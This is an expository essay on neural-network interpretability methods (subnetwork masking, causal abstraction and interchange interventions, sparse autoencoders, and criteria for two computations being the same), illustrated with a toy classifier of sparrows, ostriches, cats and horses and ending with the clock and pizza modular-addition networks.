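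The results after removal matter more, because masking can produce working subnetworks even in untrained networks, as Lepori and colleagues confirmed by repeating the procedure on random weights. When those subnetworks were removed, the untrained ResNet50s fell to chance on both tests, which wasn't the expected pattern. In this comparison, the trained ResNet50s differed significantly from untrained ones for three of the six subroutines, the same three as in the table.

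Some of the gap between the trained networks and the untrained controls could come from the choice of mask settings. For each trained network and subroutine, the researchers searched 24 settings and kept the one that gave the strongest separation after removal on validation data. They reused those settings for the untrained networks instead of running a separate search.

Lepori and colleagues interpret the number-and-contact results as evidence of a small, separate subnetwork for contact and a more diffuse implementation of number. But "small" doesn't fit two of the three ResNet50s, where the contact masks kept 31–42% of the weights in the layers they covered, while the number masks kept 1–2.5%. If so few weights can compute number but removing them has no selective effect, the network may have another way of computing it.

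They also measured how much the masks overlapped in one ResNet50 trained on inside-and-number. The score is again IoU, the number of weights in every mask divided by the number in at least one. Three masks learned separately for "inside" scored 0.96–0.99 in every layer, so the search kept finding nearly the same weights. The three for "number" scored 0.13–0.52. To compare the two subroutines, they used the weights common to all three masks for each. These two sets overlapped by 0.03–0.12 in the convolutional layers and 0.24–0.32 in the last two layers. Random masks of these sizes would overlap by about 0.1 at most on average, so in the convolutional layers the two subroutines share about as many weights as they would by chance.

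For leg count and size, the same result would support the claim that the two computations use different weights. It would not show how either one works, and Lepori and colleagues make no claim about how a network implements a particular subroutine. For example, a subnetwork for "number" might count shapes or respond to the total length of their outlines.

### When the map does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove that causal abstraction places almost no constraint on the hypothesis if the map can be any reversible function. Given any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, some map gives perfect interchange accuracy. The proof makes the following assumptions:

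- There are at most countably many possible inputs, as is true of digital images.
- Every layer has different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information.
- In every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

The second assumption is the most doubtful for a classifier. The four-animal classifier violates it because every cat produces the same L and S. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, the assumption almost always holds for transformers before training.

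In the network with one unit per animal, the map used to read the activations can compute leg count even though the network doesn't. Suppose a lookup table recodes each animal's four activations so that the first coordinate is leg count and the second is size. The cat becomes (4, 1, 0, 0), the ostrich (2, 2, 0, 0), the sparrow (2, 1, 0, 0) and the horse (4, 2, 0, 0). Giving the cat the ostrich's first coordinate produces (2, 1, 0, 0), which the table decodes as the sparrow's activations, so the network outputs "sparrow". Every other swap among the four animals works too, although the leg counts came from the table rather than the network. A reversible linear map can't do the same recoding, because the four animals' original activations are linearly independent and the recoded ones all lie in a plane.

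Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned. In their main task, a small network receives four vectors and must decide whether the first two and the last two are alike in this respect: either both pairs match or neither does. They compared three kinds of map: one that assigns whole units to variables, a linear one, and a non-linear one made from a reversible neural network. One hypothesis was that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. Linear maps fitted this hypothesis much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which would suggest that the results for each pair are easiest to find early on. With non-linear maps the difference disappeared, and accuracy was nearly perfect in all three layers. The most complex maps exceeded 80% accuracy even for an untrained network.

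Another hypothesis was that the network copies the first vector and works out the answer from there. Its accuracy stayed near 50% for all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues suggest that their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough. A perfect map can exist and still be hard to learn.

The result was starker when they tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing a sentence in which one of two named people gives something to the other. The causal model had a single internal variable, the order in which the names appear. With non-linear maps, they got perfect interchange accuracy on untrained models of every size they tried. They could also align the causal model, less accurately, with the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect accuracy throughout training, even though the model only began to learn the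 task around step 3,000.

One response is to restrict the map, for example to linear functions. In the same model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, which we would expect if the maps were finding something the model had learned. Sutter and colleagues share that intuition but say they can't justify it formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so they too may learn part of the task, and other research suggests that networks encode some quantities non-linearly. A linear map is still the better starting point for leg count, because if only a very complex map can find leg count, the map is probably computing much of it itself.

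Held-out tests also help if the test pictures differ enough from the training pictures. The non-linear maps for Pythia worked on new sentences with familiar names, but failed when the training and test sentences had no names in common. The equivalent for leg count would be to learn the directions from some species and test them on others, because new photographs of the same cats and horses would be too easy. Running the search on an untrained copy of the classifier gives another baseline, much like a control task for a probe.

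### When several explanations pass

Even without complicated maps, several incompatible explanations can fit the same network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each that computes exclusive or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

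They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still give the right answers when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. Assigning a logic gate to each unit in a way that matched its activations gave an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They then started from algorithms instead, testing two of the 56 candidates. They found 159 ways to map these two onto the network with perfect interchange accuracy, including several for each algorithm.

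As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect mappings from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates. A classifier with many classes may therefore have fewer alternative explanations than these toy networks.

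Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone, with three units each and a single output, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Real classifiers are too large to search exhaustively.

Preferring the simplest explanation still left many explanations tied in these experiments, and it is unclear why one extra unit should rule out a completely different algorithm. Méloux and colleagues discuss stricter criteria, such as requiring researchers to show that the parts they leave out have no causal effect. They also consider dropping the demand for a unique explanation, if the ones that pass can predict and control the network. That would be enough for someone who only wants to change the classifier's answers, but not for someone who claims that leg count and size are distinct computations, because another explanation that passes the same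 tests might not separate them.

More varied swaps can rule out some of the alternatives. A causal model that replaces leg count with "bird or mammal" passes every swap between ordinary photographs of the four animals. But suppose the source is a horse with two legs hidden behind a wall and the base is an ordinary cat. If the unit follows the number of legs in view, the swap gives L = 2 and the answer "sparrow". If it follows animal type, L stays at 4 and the answer is still "cat". A three-legged cat would be a worse source, because L = 3 and S = 1 give sparrow and cat the same score of 4.5.

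### Swaps that create states no picture produces

An alignment built from real inputs uses only values of L and S that occur in some picture, but a swap can combine them in a way that no picture does. For example, giving a cat the size from an empty scene produces L = 4 and S = 0. The network then outputs "cat" with a score of 7.5. The causal model also needs an output for a four-legged animal of no size, but no picture can show what it should be, so the researcher has to choose one. The network passes if the researcher chooses "cat" and fails if the choice is "no animal". With the four animals and the empty scene, 8 of the 25 swaps of each quantity create a combination that no picture has.

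Impossible states can also make an unused unit look important. Suppose unit A tracks leg count but has no effect on later layers, and unit D is 0 for every picture but would raise the scores of four-legged animals if it were active. An ostrich has A = 2 and D = 0, and a cat has A = 4 and D = 0. If we use the ostrich as the base and swap in the cat's value along the direction that weights A and D equally, the sum of A and D rises from 2 to 4 while their difference stays the same, which gives A = 3 and D = 1. Because D is now active, the network's answer shifts towards a four-legged animal, as if the network had been using the leg count in A.

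Makelov and others raised this dormant-pathway problem for distributed alignment search. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and others replied that the method's explanation still predicts and controls the network's behaviour. That reply is reasonable if the goal is control. But the claim that a part computes leg count is about what the network does with ordinary pictures, and D does nothing when the network processes those.

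Requiring a linear map wouldn't reveal the mistake, because this swap is linear, and neither would testing on held-out pictures, because D is 0 for every picture. Swapping the units separately would reveal it, because A has no effect on the answer and D has the same value in both pictures. More generally, a researcher can compare the activations after a swap with those from real pictures, and give little weight to the swap if its activations are far from all of them. The problem doesn't arise in the tidy network, because every combination of leg count and size belongs to one of the four animals. It would arise with more species, because no ordinary photograph shows a horse-sized animal with eight legs.

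## Whether the network works with animals or with their attributes

Interchange interventions test a hypothesis that the researcher already has, such as that the network computes leg count and size. But the same activations could also be described as representing animals. In the tidy classifier, only a horse gives L = 4 and S = 2, so "horse" describes the two numbers as accurately as "four legs, large". To choose between the descriptions, we need to know what the rest of the network does with the numbers, and both descriptions may apply.

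### A thousand animals in fifty dimensions

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, proposed an example in which a network does use both. It is aimed at the last of three assumptions that researchers often make together:

1. Each feature is a single number. Feature i has the value cᵢ(x) on input x.
2. Each feature has a direction fᵢ in activation space, and a weighted sum of the activations a(x) approximately recovers its value: cᵢ(x) ≈ fᵢ · a(x).
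3. The features add up to the activations: a(x) = Σ cᵢ(x) fᵢ.

The third does not follow from the other two. Imagine a language model with a feature for each of a thousand animals. Few texts mention more than a handful of animals, so these features are sparse. The model represents them in a fifty-dimensional subspace of its activation space, spanned by directions for fifty attributes such as furriness, size and tail length. The direction for "elephant" is a fixed mixture of all fifty. The attributes are not sparse, because every animal has some value for each of them.

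Some later subnetworks read the animal directions, meaning that they take the weighted sum of activations along them. One might retrieve facts about elephants, for example. Others read the attribute directions, perhaps to infer that a furry animal in the room could bother someone with allergies. Subnetworks unrelated to animals might also read the size direction, for the size of houses or economies.

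The animals and the attributes are therefore all features of this model, 1,050 in total. Each is a single number, so the first assumption holds. The second holds approximately, because the animals are in superposition but two unrelated animals typically overlap by only about 1/√50, or 0.14.

The third assumption fails. When a text mentions an elephant, the elephant direction accounts for the whole activation in this subspace. The fifty attribute directions, each scaled by the elephant's value for that attribute, also add up to the whole activation. The sum of all 1,050 features is therefore 2a(x), twice the real activation. Halving every value corrects the sum, but then "elephant" has a value of ½ in the description, while the subnetwork that looks up elephant facts receives 1.

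### Six ways to describe a horse

The four-animal classifier shows the same problem in two dimensions. Write each activation as (L, S), and allow six directions: the four animals, one leg (1, 0) and one unit of size (0, 1). All of these descriptions give the horse's activation, (4, 2):

| Description | Sum |
| --- | --- |
| A horse | (4, 2) |
| Four legs and two units of size | 4(1, 0) + 2(0, 1) |
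| Half a horse, two legs and one unit of size | ½(4, 2) + 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) |
| A cat and one unit of size | (4, 1) + (0, 1) |
| An ostrich and two legs | (2, 2) + 2(1, 0) |
| A cat and an ostrich, minus a sparrow | (4, 1) + (2, 2) − (2, 1) |

The last row works because the four animal directions are linearly dependent:

sparrow + horse = (2, 1) + (4, 2) = (6, 3) = (4, 1) + (2, 2) = cat + ostrich

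If a layer added together the activations for two animals in one picture, (6, 3) could mean either pair.

Mixing animals with attributes makes the problem worse, because the horse's activation then equals t horses plus (1 − t) times "four legs and two units of size" for any number t. The first three rows show t = 1, t = 0 and t = ½, and the activation doesn't determine which value to use. If we insist on the natural values and count one horse, four legs and two units of size together, the sum is (8, 4), which is twice the horse's activation.

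Unlike Bushnaq's model, the small classifier has too few dimensions for the second assumption to hold for animals. No weighted sum can give 1 for a horse and 0 for the other three animals, because it would have to give 1 for sparrow plus horse and 0 for cat plus ostrich, which are the same point. A later unit can still pick out horses with a threshold, since ReLU(L + 2S − 7) is 1 for a horse and 0 for the other animals and the empty scene.

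### What a sparse autoencoder looks for

In a real network the researcher doesn't start with a list of directions. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations h in two steps:

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

ĥ = W_d f + b_d

Each entry of f is called a latent. It measures how strongly one direction is present, and the matrix W_d holds the directions themselves, which together make up the dictionary. The vector b_d is a fixed starting point. Training adjusts all of these to minimise

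‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises active latents. Keeping every direction at length 1 prevents the autoencoder from reducing the second term by using tiny latents and very long directions.

Demian Till argues in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the second term may lead latents to represent common combinations of features instead of the individual features. Suppose two features at right angles both have strength 1. The term is 1 + 1 = 2 if two separate latents represent them, but √2, or about 1.41, if a single latent points diagonally between them.

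*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, an essay written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, applies this to a layer that represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. Later layers use colour and shape separately. An autoencoder with four latents would still learn the four combinations, because it could then represent each object with one active latent instead of two.

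The four animals have the same structure. Suppose an autoencoder is trained on equal numbers of pictures of each, and its starting point is the average activation, (3, 1.5). Each animal is then 1 away from the average in L and 0.5 away in S. With one latent per animal, the penalty for every picture is √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12. With separate latents for "more legs", "fewer legs", "larger" and "smaller", it is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Both dictionaries can reproduce the activations exactly, so the autoencoder learns the one with the lower penalty, whose latents are sparrow, ostrich, cat and horse. It would do so even if every later unit used only L or only S, because its training objective doesn't include the later units.

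### From "giraffe" to "fat giraffe"

A larger dictionary doesn't solve this. Consider a model that draws animals. Its first thirty layers turn a request into fifty attributes, and the next thirty draw a picture from those attributes alone. An autoencoder trained on the second half would probably find "giraffe" and "elephant", though that half uses neither. With more latents, it would start to find "fat giraffe". Someone who set the fifty attributes by hand to suit a unicorn would get a drawing of a unicorn, even if the training data contained none. The drawing layers work with attributes, so a list of animals wouldn't show that they can do this.

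Researchers call this breaking up of latents feature splitting. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* describes it as a general limitation of autoencoders, because training bigger ones on the same model gives finer features instead of converging on one true set. If the horses in our pictures had sizes from 1.8 to 2.2, a larger dictionary could reduce its error by giving small and large horses separate latents, without any change to the classifier. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* reports something similar in GPT-2 small, an early language model, where autoencoders divide the curve that records word position into many short segments.

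Autoencoders don't always learn latents for combinations of features. The essay's own discussion includes a counterexample with two groups of nine features, where three from each group are active at a time. Latents for pairs would need 3 × 3 = 9 active at once, while latents for single features would need only 3 + 3 = 6. A critic of the drawing example also defended autoencoders, arguing that a language model does a huge number of tasks, so a dictionary of limited size may not have room for a thousand animals and may represent fifty attributes instead. That is plausible, but the attributes would then appear because of the dictionary's size and the mix of training data, and the autoencoder could equally learn attributes from a network that works with animals.

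*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* describes an experiment on the smallest such case, a network that compressed four features into two dimensions. Every input contained one feature from each of two pairs, like a colour and a shape. When both features always had the same strength, only one of five autoencoders found even one of the four features, and the other directions they learned were mostly combinations. When the strengths varied independently, almost all the autoencoders, across a range of settings, learned the combinations. When three-quarters of the inputs instead contained a single feature, the autoencoders found the original features more often, but still not reliably.

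Commenters objected that the first of these data sets had the combinations built in. With equal strengths, every activation lies on one of two diagonals, so the diagonals are the natural directions and finding them was correct. The experiment's author agreed. The result is therefore poor evidence that autoencoders malfunction. But the objection supports Bushnaq's argument, because the experimenters knew which four features they had put in, and the activations alone gave no reason to prefer those four.

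Autoencoders can also fail when there are correct features to find. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that they mix correlated features when the average number of active latents is set too low or too high, and that most autoencoders in use probably have it too low. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used artificial data with known features and found that the autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. Better training might fix these failures, but it would not give an autoencoder any information about whether later layers use "horse" or "large".

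### What the later layers read

The proposed remedy is to define the network's features by what its later computation uses. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which summarise patterns in a layer, from features of the model, which the network's computations use. One way to look for features of the model is to draw the whole computation as a graph, with features as nodes, and choose the features that give the fewest connections.

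We can try this on the four animals by adding two later units to the classifier. Unit H is the horse detector from before, ReLU(L + 2S − 7). Unit G outputs ReLU(S − 1), which is 1 for an ostrich or a horse and 0 otherwise. If the nodes are animals, H depends on one node and G on two. If the nodes are leg count and size, H depends on two and G on one. Each choice gives three connections and makes one unit look more complicated than it needs to.

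The difference becomes large in Bushnaq's model. Suppose one later subnetwork reads each of the 1,050 features. The connection counts are then:

| Nodes | Per animal reader | Per attribute reader | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Animals | 1 | 1,000 | 51,000 |
| Attributes | 50 | 1 | 50,050 |
| Both, at half strength | 51 | 1,001 | 101,050 |
| The direction each subnetwork reads | 1 | 1 | 1,050 |

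Only a few of the thousand animals appear in any one text, so the first row overstates how messy the graph would look for a single input. Still, no single dictionary makes both kinds of subnetwork simple, and including everything at half strength is the worst choice. The last row describes the layer separately for each subnetwork, according to what that subnetwork takes from it. By this criterion, the model works with elephants in one place and with size in another.

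We can find the direction a later quantity depends on from its gradient, which measures how much the quantity changes when each activation changes slightly. When G is active, its gradient is (0, 1), so it depends only on size. One reader of the essay tried this on a layer of ten ReLU units whose combined output approximates x². Only one direction in that layer affects the output, and the reader could find it from the gradients but not from standard summaries of the activations.

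Knowing which direction a score reads doesn't always settle what to call that direction. The horse score in the original classifier, 4L + 2S − 10, reads the direction (4, 2), which is exactly the horse's activation, but other animals also contribute to the score. Before the constant is subtracted, a horse contributes 20, a cat 18, an ostrich 12 and a sparrow 10. With animals as nodes, each of the four animal scores has four connections, making 16 in total, compared with two each and 8 in total when the nodes are L and S. Leg count and size give the simpler graph here because the animal directions overlap so much. In fifty dimensions they would overlap far less, and a subnetwork that read the elephant direction would respond mainly to elephants.

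### Objections to the animal example

Several commenters thought that only the attributes should be called features in Bushnaq's model. If "elephant" is only a combination of attributes, the model cannot represent an elephant apart from them, and it may be unable to represent a tiny or furry elephant. The four-animal classifier does have this limitation. A cat-sized horse would have L = 4 and S = 1, so the classifier would output "cat".

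Bushnaq accepted that such a model can't combine an animal with arbitrary values of its attributes, but replied that fifty dimensions leave much more room than two. Adding "tiny" to "elephant" changes the elephant reading by only about 0.14, so a subnetwork that stores elephant facts would still respond. The side effects are mild. For example, "cute rabbit" comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone because "rabbit" also contributes some cuteness. The model can add only on the order of √50, or seven, attributes in this way, but a model with randomly chosen directions has a similar limit.

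Bushnaq answered the claim that attributes are the basic features by noting that every direction is also a combination of individual units, yet nobody concludes that the units are the only real features. This reply seems right provided some subnetwork reads the elephant direction as a whole. Nothing in the drawing model does, so the commenters' description is better for that model.

Another commenter proposed giving each animal its own label direction, separate from its attributes. The model could then distinguish a small, furry, pink elephant from a small, furry, pink rabbit, and a dictionary of labels and attributes would add up to the activations. Bushnaq offered a version with fifty dimensions for attributes and another fifty in which the animals have random directions, and expected the same problem. Whether the problem recurs depends on what the elephant subnetwork reads. The commenter's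 dictionary works if the subnetwork reads only the label part. If it reads the whole elephant direction, the attributes also contribute to its input, and in that dictionary the subnetwork would connect to all fifty of them.

A third suggestion was to use whichever description is shortest for each input. An ordinary rabbit would be "rabbit", and an unusually cute one would be "rabbit" plus a little "cute". For a slightly oversized horse with activation (4, 2.2), the shortest description is a horse plus 0.2 units of size. But a later unit that reads size receives 2.2, so the network does not use the 0.2 in the description.

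Some critics of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* doubted that the mismatch matters in practice. They argued that if an autoencoder finds "red square" and "red circle", a researcher can add their effects to get the effect of "red", and can test any proposed feature by changing it and watching the output. The authors replied that the first defence would apply equally to the network's individual units, which describe the activations perfectly but are often hard to understand. They agreed that interventions provide some evidence, but said that changing a direction close to the one the network uses would also affect the output. They also conceded that their argument isn't conclusive, which is why they put "may be" in the title.

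The mismatch is harmless for some purposes. Someone who wants a warning whenever a horse appears can use a "horse" latent whether or not the network reads it.

Bushnaq suggests reversing the usual order by first dividing up the network's weights, then inferring its features from the directions that the resulting parts read and write. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, have since applied a method of this kind to a language model with 67 million parameters, and report less feature splitting than with methods based on activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) combines the two approaches by decomposing activations and weights together. No published experiment appears to test the animal-and-attribute case itself. A direct test would be to train a small network to name the animal at one output and give its size at another, with both outputs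 fed by the same layer, and then check whether a method that uses no information about the two outputs recovers both the animals and their sizes.

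## Senses in which two computations can be the same

In "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951), the philosopher W. V. Quine pointed out that "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" may apply to exactly the same creatures and still differ in meaning. If so, a heart detector and a kidney detector would agree about every animal that anyone could bring in, although one responds to an organ that pumps blood and the other to an organ that filters it. Whether the two detectors perform the same computation depends on what has to match:

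1. the outputs on the inputs that occur
2. the outputs on every possible input
3. the algorithm, meaning the steps from input to output
4. the place and role in the network, meaning what drives each part and what each part affects
5. the meaning, or what the output stands for

Two computations can meet any one of these standards and still fail the next. The heart and kidney detectors agree on all the animals that occur, but they would disagree on a creature with a heart and no kidneys. Doubling a number and then adding two always gives the same result as adding one and then doubling, but the steps differ. Two copies of a leg counter follow the same steps, but they have different roles if only one of them is used to compute the class scores.

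The last pair involves two classifiers with identical weights, each with a unit that counts vertical strokes. One classifier sorts animals, and its unit outputs 2 for a sparrow and 4 for a horse. The other sorts buildings, and its unit outputs 2 for a gateway and 4 for a temple front. The unit has the same place and role in both networks, but it represents the number of legs in one and the number of columns in the other.

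In the table, "open" means that the description of the pair doesn't settle the question.

| Pair | Inputs that occur | Every possible input | Algorithm | Place and role | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart detector and kidney detector | Same | Different | Different | Open | Different |
| 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) | Same | Same | Different | Open | Same |
| Two copies of a leg counter, one unused | Same | Same | Same | Different | Disputed |
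| Stroke counter for animals and for buildings | Same | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Accurate leg counter and careless leg counter | Different | Different | Different | Open | Same |

The careless leg counter is included because the standards can't be ranked from weakest to strongest. It fails most of them, but its output still represents the number of legs, which is why we can call that output wrong. Whether the unused copy means leg count is disputed because people disagree about where meaning comes from. Olah argues that a variable gets its meaning from how the rest of the program uses it, in which case the unused copy has none. If meaning comes from what a unit responds to, both copies mean leg count.

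### A classifier trained on sparrows and horses

Suppose we train the classifier only on sparrows, horses and empty scenes. Leg count L and size S are 2 and 1 for a sparrow, 4 and 2 for a horse, and 0 and 0 for an empty scene, so L = 2S in every picture and either quantity determines the other. Having four legs and being large are therefore coextensive in these pictures, as are having two legs and being small.

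The network now needs only one intermediate quantity, m. For example, it could use scores of m − 1 for sparrow, 2m − 4 for horse and 0 for no animal. The training pictures don't determine what m is:

| m | Sparrow | Horse | Ostrich | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg count, L | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Doubled size, 2S | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Average of L and 2S | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Smaller of L and 2S | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

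All four versions classify the training pictures perfectly. A picture of an ostrich distinguishes leg count from size, because a network that uses leg count will classify it as a sparrow and one that uses size will classify it as a horse. A network that uses the average of the two will be tied. The ostrich can't distinguish leg count from the smaller of the two quantities, so the researcher also needs a picture of a cat.

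Agreement on the training pictures therefore doesn't show that "four-legged" and "large" mean the same thing. Whether the network itself distinguishes leg count from size depends on how it responds to the animals missing from those pictures. If one unit outputs 2 for an ostrich and another outputs 4, the network distinguishes the two, even though nothing in its training required it to. If the only relevant unit outputs 3 for both an ostrich and a cat, the network computes a single blend of the two, and neither "leg count" nor "size" is a good name for it.

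The network's final answer may not distinguish these cases. A network could hold L and 2S in separate units and average them only in the last layer. It would then tie on an ostrich, just as a network with one blended unit would, so the researcher also has to look at the units.

Ostriches are easy to photograph, but there may be no natural creature with a heart and no kidneys. A classifier accepts any picture, though, so a researcher can draw a case that doesn't occur in nature.

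### Agreement on every possible input

Each colour photograph described at the start consists of 150,528 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible inputs has more than 362,000 digits. Nobody can test two networks on all of them, so anyone who claims that the networks always agree has to prove it from the weights.

It is sometimes easy to prove that two networks with different weights compute the same function. *Affine Symmetries and Neural Network Identifiability* (Vlačić and Bölcskei, 2020) studies such networks. For example, if a network uses the S-shaped function tanh instead of ReLU, flipping the signs of a unit's bias and of all its incoming and outgoing weights doesn't change the function the network computes, because tanh(−t) = −tanh(t).

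Even the number of units can differ. Let ρ(t) equal t between 0 and 1, and stay at 0 below that range and at 1 above it. Then

ρ(t) = ½ρ(2t) + ½ρ(2t − 1)

so two units can do the work of one. Repeating the replacement gives endlessly many networks that compute the same function. As Vlačić and Bölcskei note, the choice can only grow if the networks need to agree on just a finite sample, as the sparrows and horses illustrate.

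Few people would say that flipping signs creates a new algorithm. But some computations that always give the same output seem to be different algorithms. Yanofsky's *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* gives quicksort and mergesort as an example, which both sort a list. Quicksort splits the list into elements below and above a chosen element and sorts each part, while mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves.

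### No all-purpose definition of "same algorithm"

Yanofsky proposes treating an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, but calls the choice of what counts as the same "really a subjective decision". Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When are two algorithms the same?* that no precise equivalence relation captures the everyday notion of two algorithms being the same.

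One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. The usual version uses remainders. For 48 and 18, dividing 48 by 18 leaves 12, dividing 18 by 12 leaves 6, and dividing 12 by 6 leaves 0, so the answer is 6. Another version, closer to what Euclid wrote, repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger, which turns 48 and 18 into 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, and finally 6 and 6. This version takes more steps and suits a machine that can't divide, but mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm.

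Whether two computations count as the same can also depend on a person's purpose. Suppose a program has to compute f(g(x)), where g(x) is a long string of characters. It can compute g(x) once and store it, or recompute each character whenever f needs it. Storing the string saves time but uses more memory. A programmer short of memory has good reason to call these different algorithms, while one with plenty of time and memory may regard the difference as a detail.

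Even for one person with one purpose, being the same algorithm may not be an equivalence relation. An equivalence relation requires that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Some versions of quicksort take three elements of the list and split the list around their median. Using five elements instead hardly seems to make a new algorithm, nor does using seven instead of five. But if we keep adding elements, the program eventually finds the median of the whole list, which is about as much work as sorting it. Most people would call that a different algorithm, even though each change seemed trivial.

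These arguments count against an all-purpose definition, not against a definition chosen for a particular job. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, first fix a level of abstraction. They then call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test doesn't require anyone to write the algorithm down:

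1. Make variants of both networks by altering parts that don't matter for the task.
2. Check whether each network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, ignoring differences that a linear map can remove.
3. Repeat with more variants. The score is 1 if the two outcomes are equally common, and 0 if a network's own variant is always closer.

They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-written solutions sorted the list and two counted its elements, and they made 100 networks for each. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting solutions and 0.01 between a sorting solution and a counting one, so the test detected smaller differences among the sorting solutions as well as the larger difference between sorting and counting.

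The test ignores linear maps, so it would treat a layer that holds L and S the same as one that holds P and Q, which seems right. But its result depends on which inputs are used. On pictures of sparrows and horses alone, a layer that holds L and a layer that holds 2S have identical activations, so the test could not distinguish them.

### Learning speed as evidence of an algorithm

The functions 2x + 2 and 2(x + 1) are harder to tell apart because they give the same output for every input. A linear probe can't show whether the network computes 2x or x + 1 as an intermediate value. Both are linear functions of x, so a probe that can read one can also read the other.

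An interchange intervention doesn't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1) either. Suppose the input is 3 and we swap in the intermediate value from an input of 5. If that value is 2x, it changes from 6 to 10, and adding two gives 12. If it is x + 1, it changes from 4 to 6, and doubling also gives 12.

Morrison, in *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, proposes looking at how quickly the network learns other functions. The idea is that a network will learn a new function faster if its current algorithm needs fewer changes:

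| New function | Changes from 2x + 2 | Changes from 2(x + 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4x + 2 | One: the multiplier | Two, to reach 4(x + ½) |
| 4x + 4 | Two: the multiplier and the constant | One, to reach 4(x + 1) |

In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters tried this on 100 small networks that had learned 2x + 2. They retrained each network on six pairs of new functions like the pair in the table, and attributed an algorithm to the network if at least five pairs favoured it. They classified 13 networks as using 2x + 2 and 54 as using 2(x + 1), and left 33 unclassified.

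If each of the six results were a coin flip, about 22 networks would have received a label by chance, far fewer than 67, so the networks evidently have lasting tendencies. But the six pairs resemble one another, so anything that makes a network learn 4x + 4 quickly will probably help with 8x + 8 too. The coin-flip calculation doesn't show whether that tendency comes from an algorithm.

They also tested image classifiers on a question closer to the one about leg count and size. Each network had to sort four shapes into two groups and use the group together with other properties, such as colour and area. It could have a joint detector for each group or a separate detector for each shape. A network with separate detectors should learn a new grouping quickly, while one with joint detectors should more easily learn to use the other properties differently when the groups stay the same. Of 60 networks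 trained on flat shapes, 29 behaved as if they had joint detectors and 24 as if they had separate ones. For networks trained on pictures of solid shapes, the numbers were 20 and 36.

Standard comparisons of activations didn't reveal these categories, and comparisons of weights showed them only faintly. Measuring learning speed may have detected something the other methods missed, or the categories may not correspond to algorithms.

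Morrison and colleagues built a small network by hand that anyone inspecting its parts would say computes 2x + 2. With ordinary gradient descent, it learned 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4, as expected. But when they added a penalty for differences between its weights, it learned 4x + 4 faster. If learning speed is used to decide which algorithm a network has, the answer can therefore change with the training rule even when the network starts from the same weights.

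Morrison accepts that consequence and defines a network's algorithm by its learning speed. This seems hard to justify if the question is how a finished classifier handles a picture, because its weights don't change while it does so. A network that can't learn would also have no algorithm by this definition. Learning speed is more plausible as evidence of a network's algorithm than as its definition. The sparrow-and-horse classifier doesn't require that evidence, because testing it on an ostrich and a cat is a quicker way to find out whether it uses leg count or size.

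### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether trained networks use the same algorithm concerns modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock, so that 8 + 6 = 2 when there are 12 numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do this with 59 numbers. There are 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible questions, and both kinds of network, clock and pizza, answer all of them correctly. No other inputs are possible, so any difference between the networks must lie in how they get their answers.

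Both methods begin by placing the numbers on a circle. With 12 numbers in their usual clock positions, each step is an angle w of 30 degrees. The "clock" method adds the angles of a and b, which requires multiplying their coordinates together. The "pizza" method averages the two points and works out which slice of the circle the midpoint falls in. This requires only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily provide. For each possible answer c, the two methods produce these scores:

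clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza's extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 12, the sums 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 11 + 5 all equal 4, but the factor is 1 for 2 + 2, 0.87 for 1 + 3 and 0 for 11 + 5. The points for 11 and 5 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which belongs to no slice. Networks compensate by combining several circles that order the numbers differently.

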